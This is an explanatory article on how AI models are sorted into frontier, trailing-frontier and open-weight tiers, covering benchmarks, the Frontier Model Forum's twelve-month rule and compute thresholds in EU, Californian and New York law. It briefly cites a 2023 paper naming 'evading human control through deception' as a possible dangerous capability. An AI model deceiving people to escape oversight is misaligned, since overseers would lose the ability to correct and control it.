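# How AI models are classified as frontier, trailing frontier or open-source frontier

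## What the three labels mean and what they are used for

Developers, researchers and lawmakers sort AI language models into tiers by how close each one is to the best available. "Frontier" models are at or near the top, "trailing frontier" models are a short distance below them, and "open-source frontier" models are the most capable ones that anyone can download. No standards body maintains these labels, and the people who use them disagree about which models belong in each tier. Two guides published on 15 May 2026 use "frontier" in different senses. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, lists seven frontier models, two of which (DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3) anyone could download. *Open and Closed* (2026), from the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes frontier models as "universally proprietary or closed".

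A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. It writes answers, essays and computer code by repeating this step. Current models also work as agents, running commands, reading the results and continuing until they complete a task.

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a model that determine its predictions. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights. Training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, modify it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Everyone else has to send requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs.

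A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real problem reports from software projects, and a model's score is the share it resolves. A benchmark stops being useful for telling tiers apart once nearly every model passes it. GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems once separated strong models from weak ones, but by late 2024, according to RedMonk, an open DeepSeek model matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

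A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The simplest kind is a weighted average. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. These weights are a choice that affects the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 5 of its index in October, with more private questions and new agent tasks, the measured gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka therefore records the index version and date beside every score. Another kind of index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Artificial Analysis' *AI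 Trends* uses one, the Progress Index, to place models from different years on a single scale.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, compute is also easy to count and hard to fake, which is why the European Union, California and New York write their legal thresholds in FLOP. But compute is only an input, and better data or a better method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

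### The labels and the models that carry them

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at a stated date. The term "describes a position rather than a technology", as Rijo puts it, so the date is part of the definition. In early December 2026 the label fits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Which of them is best depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design, finance and law, while Fable 5.2 leads on the Progress Index. Laboratories may also hold stronger models that they have not released, which the definition excludes because they are not available.

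Where the group ends is largely a matter of taste. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported ratings from a public site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with a rating of 1,503. xAI and Google were within ten points of it, OpenAI was 22 points behind, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. These are Elo points, as used in chess, so Anthropic's 79-point lead over DeepSeek means that voters would prefer its answer about 61% of the time. The institute put all six in the top tier, but someone else could reasonably have drawn the line after OpenAI.

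Trailing frontier models are a short distance behind the best. The previous generation's flagships are the obvious candidates. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out at the start of September 2026, and Anthropic released its successor about ten weeks later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.1 was then superseded, although its weights had not changed.

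The open-source frontier consists of the most capable models whose weights anyone can download at a stated date. The leading one in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rates that model roughly level with Fable 5.1. This label has at least one published rule. The web chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts a model as part of the "open-source frontier" if it beat every earlier open-weight model, and 23 of the chart's 324 open models qualified.

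"Open-source frontier" is the label in use, but "open-weight frontier" would be more accurate. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, and calls the rest "open weights". By that standard, almost no model near the frontier is open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for. Licences can also add conditions. Kimi K3's, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and exceed $20 million in revenue. RedMonk defines the terms by licence instead, calling a model "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence, even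 if its training data is not released, and "open weight" if its licence is restrictive. DeepSeek's models, which carry the permissive MIT licence, are therefore fully open by RedMonk's definition but open-weight by Lambert's.

### Capability and access

"Frontier" and "trailing frontier" classify models by capability alone, while "open-source frontier" refers to the most capable models among those with openly available weights. One model can therefore have two labels. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models and is slightly behind the best closed ones, so it belongs to the open-source frontier and, on most readings, to the trailing frontier as well.

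Access, like capability, is a matter of degree. Artificial Analysis (2025) objected to calling models open or closed based only on access to their weights, and built a broader Openness Index. The index awards up to 6 points for the availability of the model and its licence, and up to 12 for disclosure of data, methods and code. Artificial Analysis plots this score against intelligence, which keeps the two measures separate. Access also varies among closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedicine have to apply for access to Mythos.

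Because the two questions are independent, an open-weight leader can outscore a closed model that many people would call trailing. In the October 2026 index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's range, at 36. But Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights, and the best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. The open-weight leader passed Haiku 5.5 only when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

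The overlap between open and closed models dates back to at least 2024. *RouteLLM* (2024) sorted models into ten tiers by their scores in public voting and put the downloadable Qwen1.5-72B one tier above the closed Claude 2.0. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, so every other closed model ranked below four open ones. The ranking also depends on the skill being tested. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, placed two closed models below four open-weight ones overall. Open-weight models were better at locating objects in a picture (86.97 against 81.57), while closed models were better mainly at following an object over time.

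### Four ways to make "trailing frontier" exact

"Trailing frontier" has no standard definition, and nobody appears to have published a rule for which models qualify. The closest scheme is one that Kalra (2025) introduced for the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness. The scheme has three performance classes: Latest, Full and Limited. Models in the Full class "don't necessarily lead in benchmarks" but perform well across general tasks. This resembles trailing, but Kalra gives no score or age at which a model drops from Latest to Full. The Limited class also groups small, purpose-built models with old ones, although the two fall behind for different reasons.

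One could define the label by the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached a given model's score. Raschka does this for open-weight models, and the same calculation works for closed ones. The rule might then be "between one and six months behind". This is easy to understand, but it requires a scale that stays constant over the years, and every model's count rises by one each day.

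Distance could instead be measured in index points, and a rule might admit every model within ten points of the leader. Points are harder to interpret than months. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, puts the open-weight gap in 2026 at about eight points, or four months, and explains the eight points by comparing them to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A ten-point rule would also have to specify the index and version, given how much the October revision changed the gap.

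A compute rule would compare the compute used to train a model with that of the largest known training run, and might label the model trailing if it used between a tenth and a half as much. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) made a similar comparison and put open models about 18 months behind closed ones in pretraining compute. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. The reference point must also move as larger models are trained. GPT-4, from March 2023, still exceeds the EU's fixed threshold, although newer models overtook it long ago.

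The last option defines a trailing model as the smaller sibling of a current flagship, regardless of measured performance. Anyone can apply this rule using a developer's price list. Yet people who classify models often label smaller siblings as frontier. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science code, lists GPT-5.4-mini under "Closed Frontier", and DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026) adds Claude Haiku 5.5 to a "Frontier Model Tracker" while noting that it trails the larger Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 would count as trailing under the sibling rule and fail the ten-point rule, since it was 22 points below the leader in October. Smaller siblings can also outperform older flagships. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 resolves 73.3% of the problems in a software benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been Anthropic's best model earlier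 in the year Haiku 4.5 was released.

### What the tiers are for, and what a mistake costs

Researchers use tiers to choose which models to test. Readers tend to generalise a result about "frontier models" to the best systems in existence, so a weak selection can mislead them about the state of the field. Selections vary widely. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* has a "frontier panel" of 39 models that reaches down to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) puts 21 models in its frontier tier and 58 in a comparison tier, which includes both older GPT, Claude and Gemini models and open-weight ones.

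*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) shows why the "frontier" label matters. It reports that small models tuned for the job rival frontier models at extracting relations between entities in a text. The frontier models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all queried in early April 2026. GPT-5.4 was a fair choice, since OpenAI did not announce GPT-5.5 until later that month. But Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and Sonnet 4.6 was weaker than Opus 4.6, which scores 91.3 to Sonnet's 74.1 on a benchmark of hard science questions. The stronger models might have done no better at relation extraction, because it is a narrower skill. Still, of the three models tested, it is mainly GPT-5.4 that justifies the word "frontier" in the title.

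Lawmakers use a tier to decide which developers have legal duties. In California, a large developer of frontier models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. A poorly drawn definition can harm both companies and the public. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* weighs several possible bases for a statutory definition, including measured capabilities, the setting in which a model operates, and technical inputs such as compute. Courts need a threshold that developers can check in advance, which favours inputs. However, the danger comes from capabilities, which compute tracks only roughly.

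The labels are also used to claim how far one group of developers trails another, usually open-weight developers behind closed ones or Chinese developers behind American ones. Someone who overstates the gap may pay for a closed model when a downloadable one would do. Overstating it is also the worse error for security, because defenders would have less time than they expect between a closed model first showing a dangerous skill and the arrival of a model with the same skill that anyone can download and alter. An index of general capability can overstate or understate the gap for a particular skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on cybersecurity tasks than the four-month average for overall capability, so a defender who planned around the average would have expected the threat too early. On a skill where open-weight models are closer than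 average, that defender would expect the threat too late.

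## The Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month rule

One published definition limits how far a frontier model may lag behind the best models. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The rule grew out of a 2023 debate over which models governments should regulate, when "frontier" referred as much to how dangerous a model was as to how it ranked.

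### From danger to rank

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues gave an early definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. They counted a model as frontier if it was close to or above the average capability of the best existing models and also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They required this difference because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. A near-copy of a leading model would not count, however capable it was.

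Two months later, in July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined the term by danger instead. Its frontier models are highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. The definition uses "could" because many of the paper's proposed precautions start before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model of the time was that dangerous, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. They excluded narrow systems, even harmful ones, such as a drug-discovery system that had proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers asked it to.

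Under this definition, a model does not leave the frontier just because a better one appears, but it could leave if society's defences improved enough to make it harmless. The authors acknowledged the drawback that someone has to judge how dangerous a model may be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. They agreed that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

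Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, twenty days after Anderljung and colleagues submitted their paper. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, again defined frontier models by rank, as large, versatile models whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, almost no model could meet this definition, because a released model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed itself. The announcement also opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, but on the same literal reading the four founders could not all have qualified at once.

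In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Naver and Samsung Electronics, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to manage severe risks from their frontier models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition includes models that equal the leaders but, strictly speaking, excludes a signatory's best model if it falls even slightly short of them.

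### The rule, clause by clause

The Forum's current rule, given in *Our mission*, is looser. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", as measured by "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments".

"General-purpose" excludes specialised systems such as the drug-discovery one. "Outperforms" means that a tie is not enough.

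Because the rule joins the two kinds of test with "or", a model can qualify on either. High-risk capability assessments test for abilities that could cause serious harm, and the Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks. A model with middling general ability could presumably qualify on its skill in biology alone. This keeps some of the 2023 concern with danger, but the test is still comparative, so a model that is only as dangerous as a year-old one does not qualify on that ground. The Forum deals with absolute levels of danger separately in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

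Under the twelve-month clause, the bar on any date is the best performance among models that were already in wide deployment a year earlier. Newer models don't affect the bar, however strong they are. A model therefore keeps the frontier label until another model at least as good has been in wide deployment for a year. The wording doesn't require the model being classified to be new or to have been released by its developer.

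The Forum uses "frontier AI" broadly to mean the state of the art, and applies the twelve-month rule only "for purposes related to its membership". It deliberately made the rule more expansive to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. If only the current leader counted, the list of eligible companies would change with every major release.

### Amazon Ergo as an example

Amazon, one of the Forum's six members by Rijo's count, released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and calls it a "frontier open-weights model" (Amazon, 2026). Two days later, Ergo stood at 323 on the Progress Index, 45 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5 was the first publicly available closed model to reach 323, on 9 June, 177 days earlier.

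Ergo has to beat the models that were in wide use in December 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro headed the Artificial Analysis index soon after, at the start of 2026. Since no closed model reached 323 until June, Ergo beats all three and qualifies. It will lose the label on 9 June 2027, a year after Fable 5's release and 190 days after its own. Any model that trails at release keeps the label for twelve months minus its lag.

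The rule also classifies as frontier most of the models that other people call trailing. Amazon compares Ergo with two closed models that it labels "previous generation", GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 4.8 first among the models then available, one point ahead of GPT-5.5. Both were therefore ahead of every model from December 2025, and both are still frontier models under the Forum's rule. On one of Amazon's private benchmarks, Opus 4.8 solved 40.8% of the tasks at the first attempt, while the current Opus 5.5, which the rule puts in the same tier, solved 85.3%.

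If "trailing" means one to six months behind, every trailing model still counts as frontier under the Forum's rule. So do the open-weight flagships that Raschka found to be two to six months behind at launch. A model falls outside the Forum's frontier only when it is a year or more behind, which few people would call a short gap.

### Which tests, how wide, and who decides

The rule does not specify which benchmarks to use, or whether a model must win on all of them, on most of them or on a weighted average. In Amazon's results, Ergo scored higher than both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software test, but far lower than both on Terminal-Bench Science, where it scored 21.3 to Astra's 67.9. The ambiguity hardly matters for Ergo, because on both tests it beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are newer than the models it has to beat.

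A more uneven model would be harder to place. Inkling 2 Small, another open-weight model in Amazon's comparison, beats Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE by 67.3 to 60.1 but loses on Terminal-Bench Science by 2.9 to 9.0. If an old model had a similar lead over a new one in science, whether the new one counted as frontier would depend on how much weight science received. Shevlane and colleagues had the same difficulty with their "average capabilities" and conceded in a footnote that it would take many judgement calls. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a definition based on capability can set specific, objective criteria or leave the evaluation to whoever interprets it later. The Forum's rule mostly does the latter.

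"Widely deployed" is vaguer still, and it is hard to apply to several releases in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to just over 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. If that counts as wide deployment, and if the model would have scored at least 323, Ergo loses its label in April 2027 instead of June. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but a week later Artificial Analysis listed it as "currently unavailable". If the rule is read as requiring twelve months of continuous availability, the twelve months would start when Fable 5 returned, and Ergo would keep its label for longer.

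It can also be unclear which version of a model sets the bar. Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with guardrails that can pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, and that Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable's score. Outside testers could not evaluate Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released publicly. OpenAI planned a similar split for Astra, with a broad release but the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). On a cybersecurity assessment, the public Astra would set a lower bar than the testers' version. The public version seems the more natural choice because it is the one in wide deployment, but the bar then depends partly on how strict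 a company's safeguards are.

The Frontier Model Forum uses the rule to decide which companies can join. Under its *Membership* criteria, an applicant must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also show a record of safety work and commit to at least three years of financial support. Representatives of member companies make up the Forum's board, so existing members presumably decide doubtful cases. They have some reason to be generous, because each new member pays fees, and some reason to keep a competitor out. Meeting the rule brings no fine or legal duty, so its vagueness matters little while it governs only membership, but it becomes a bigger problem when others use the rule as a general definition of "frontier".

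### Models that stay inside the laboratories

The comparison set contains only widely deployed models, and the strongest models are no longer among them. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic's risk report described a "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

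Model 2 could be a frontier model under the Forum's rule, which does not require a candidate to be public, but it cannot raise the standard that other models must meet. Ergo's figure of 177 days measures the distance to the public frontier, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, and nobody released anything stronger than Fable 5.2, the bar would keep rising until 9 November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2's release, and then stay at 368. Even if the internal models were years ahead, Fable 5.2 would remain a frontier model indefinitely, because it would still beat every other widely deployed model.

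This is harmless for a customer choosing among available products, but it matters more to anyone who uses the label to find the riskiest systems. Mills writes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The 2024 commitments are better here, since signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training, and to protect unreleased weights. But the commitments do not specify whether "the most advanced models" include unreleased ones. If they do, a company's public flagship might fail to match those models and so fall outside the commitments.

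### The case for the rule

Outsiders could not check a comparison set that included internal models. The Forum's version requires only release dates and test results, not knowledge of how much compute went into a model. Release dates and benchmark results are usually public. High-risk assessments are harder to check because developers run many of those tests themselves and have deeper access to the model than outsiders do.

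The rule's bar also rises automatically whenever a better model turns a year old, whereas someone has to amend a fixed compute threshold. The rule is less sensitive to benchmark changes because it depends on the order of models rather than the distance between their scores. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, a rule that admitted models within ten points of the leader would have dropped the best open-weight model. Under the Forum's rule, a revision changes a model's status only if it moves that model past a year-old one.

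These are good reasons to use the rule to describe existing models, but it would work less well as law. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a legal definition that made clear before training whether regulation would cover a planned model, and a developer has no benchmark scores to compare until it has trained the model.

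## Training-compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law

A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, because it has to set aside the chips. The European Union, California and New York all use this number to define their highest legal tier. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The two American states use 10²⁶, ten times higher.

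### Counting the operations

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the model uses every active weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more operations per active weight. Idle weights aren't counted. Many large models have them because they are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their components.

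Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta also gives. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the Californian one.

A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the hours of chip time by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama. These chips can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and Meta achieved 38% to 43% of that speed. This gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up to a quarter more than the first method, perhaps because the hours include interruptions and later fine-tuning. The difference doesn't affect Llama's legal position, but a difference of that size could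 determine whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. It still led the open-weight models of its time, and in DeepSeek's own comparison it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. The estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the best open models of mid-2025, is slightly lower at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting all of its roughly one trillion weights would wrongly raise the estimate to nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, just below the Californian threshold.

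These calculations cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever earned a good score. Generating these attempts takes operations that can't be calculated from the size of the pretraining data, so the formula gives only a minimum for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

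### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act calls its top class "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" rather than "frontier". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. It also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

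Under *Article 52* of the Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, an explanatory note in the Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), gives the reason for the second trigger: training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

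The provider can contest the classification in the same notification by arguing that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. A provider whose model performs poorly despite the large amount of compute used to train it would presumably have the strongest case.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could be designated this way despite their low compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months,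 but it must give new reasons.

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through secondary legislation called a delegated act, when better algorithms or hardware make the number outdated. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the threshold "initial" and recommends supplementing it with benchmarks. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text. Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class.

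### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, is simpler. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, regardless of how well it performs. The definition contains no presumption that can be contested and gives no official the power to designate further models.

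The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that used another 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have a frontier model. The law is less clear about a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model. The combined total exceeds the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude a company that did only the light fine-tuning.

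SB 53 also divides frontier developers by revenue, which affects their duties but not which models count as frontier models. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

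A developer comes under the law when it starts training a sufficiently large model, even if it keeps the model in-house. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer, because the law counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment.

New York's definition is nearly the same as California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version defined large developers by compute, but the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

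The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the clause on fine-tuning. It differs mostly in the duties it imposes. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the bill exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

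California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because most developers keep their figures secret. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will include any recommended updates in an annual report starting in 2028. In both states the legislature would have to pass any change, whereas in the EU the Commission can start the process itself.

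### Fixed and relative lines

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. In April 2025, an estimated 30 or so publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 were above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% interval 45 to 148).

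They began by projecting the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a published projection of 3.4 and the historical growth rate of training compute, 6.3, with the projection given three times the weight. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

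The forecast may count models that a law would not cover. Some developers release models only in countries where the law does not apply, and the EU's rules may not reach models from before August 2025. The forecast probably also misses some models, especially smaller ones, because the underlying database includes only notable models.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. These are yearly counts, whereas the 165 and 81 are running totals. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year, while the yearly count under the relative threshold stays about the same.

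A relative threshold would therefore let a regulator plan its staffing, and legislators would not have to amend the law to keep it from covering ordinary models. It would also fit the usual meaning of "frontier" better, since a model would no longer be covered as others moved ahead.

But a developer could not always tell whether the law would cover a planned model, because that would depend on the size of the largest training run, which might be a competitor's secret and could change if a competitor finished a larger one. A single enormous run could also exempt everyone else. If one company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶, even if the extra compute had brought little improvement. A model that could help someone make a weapon could still do so after falling below the threshold.

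A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by collecting compute figures confidentially and announcing a threshold each January, based on the previous year's largest training run. Developers would again know the threshold in advance, but the other two problems would remain.

Besides covering more and more unremarkable large models, a fixed threshold can miss a growing number of capable small ones, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year up to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes later stages of training, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would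 require 10²⁵ after about two years at the threefold rate, or after seven to ten months at MIRI's rates.

### The evidence from pretraining loss

The main objection to any compute threshold, fixed or relative, is that compute is a poor proxy for capability. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements relevant to this objection. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and several objections (Kaplan 2026).

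Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative logarithm of such probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%.

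Loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. This is clearest in four OpenAI models. The losses in the table come from tests on OpenAI's own code, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives both the losses and the scores.

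| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability, so a limit on loss, or prediction error, could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

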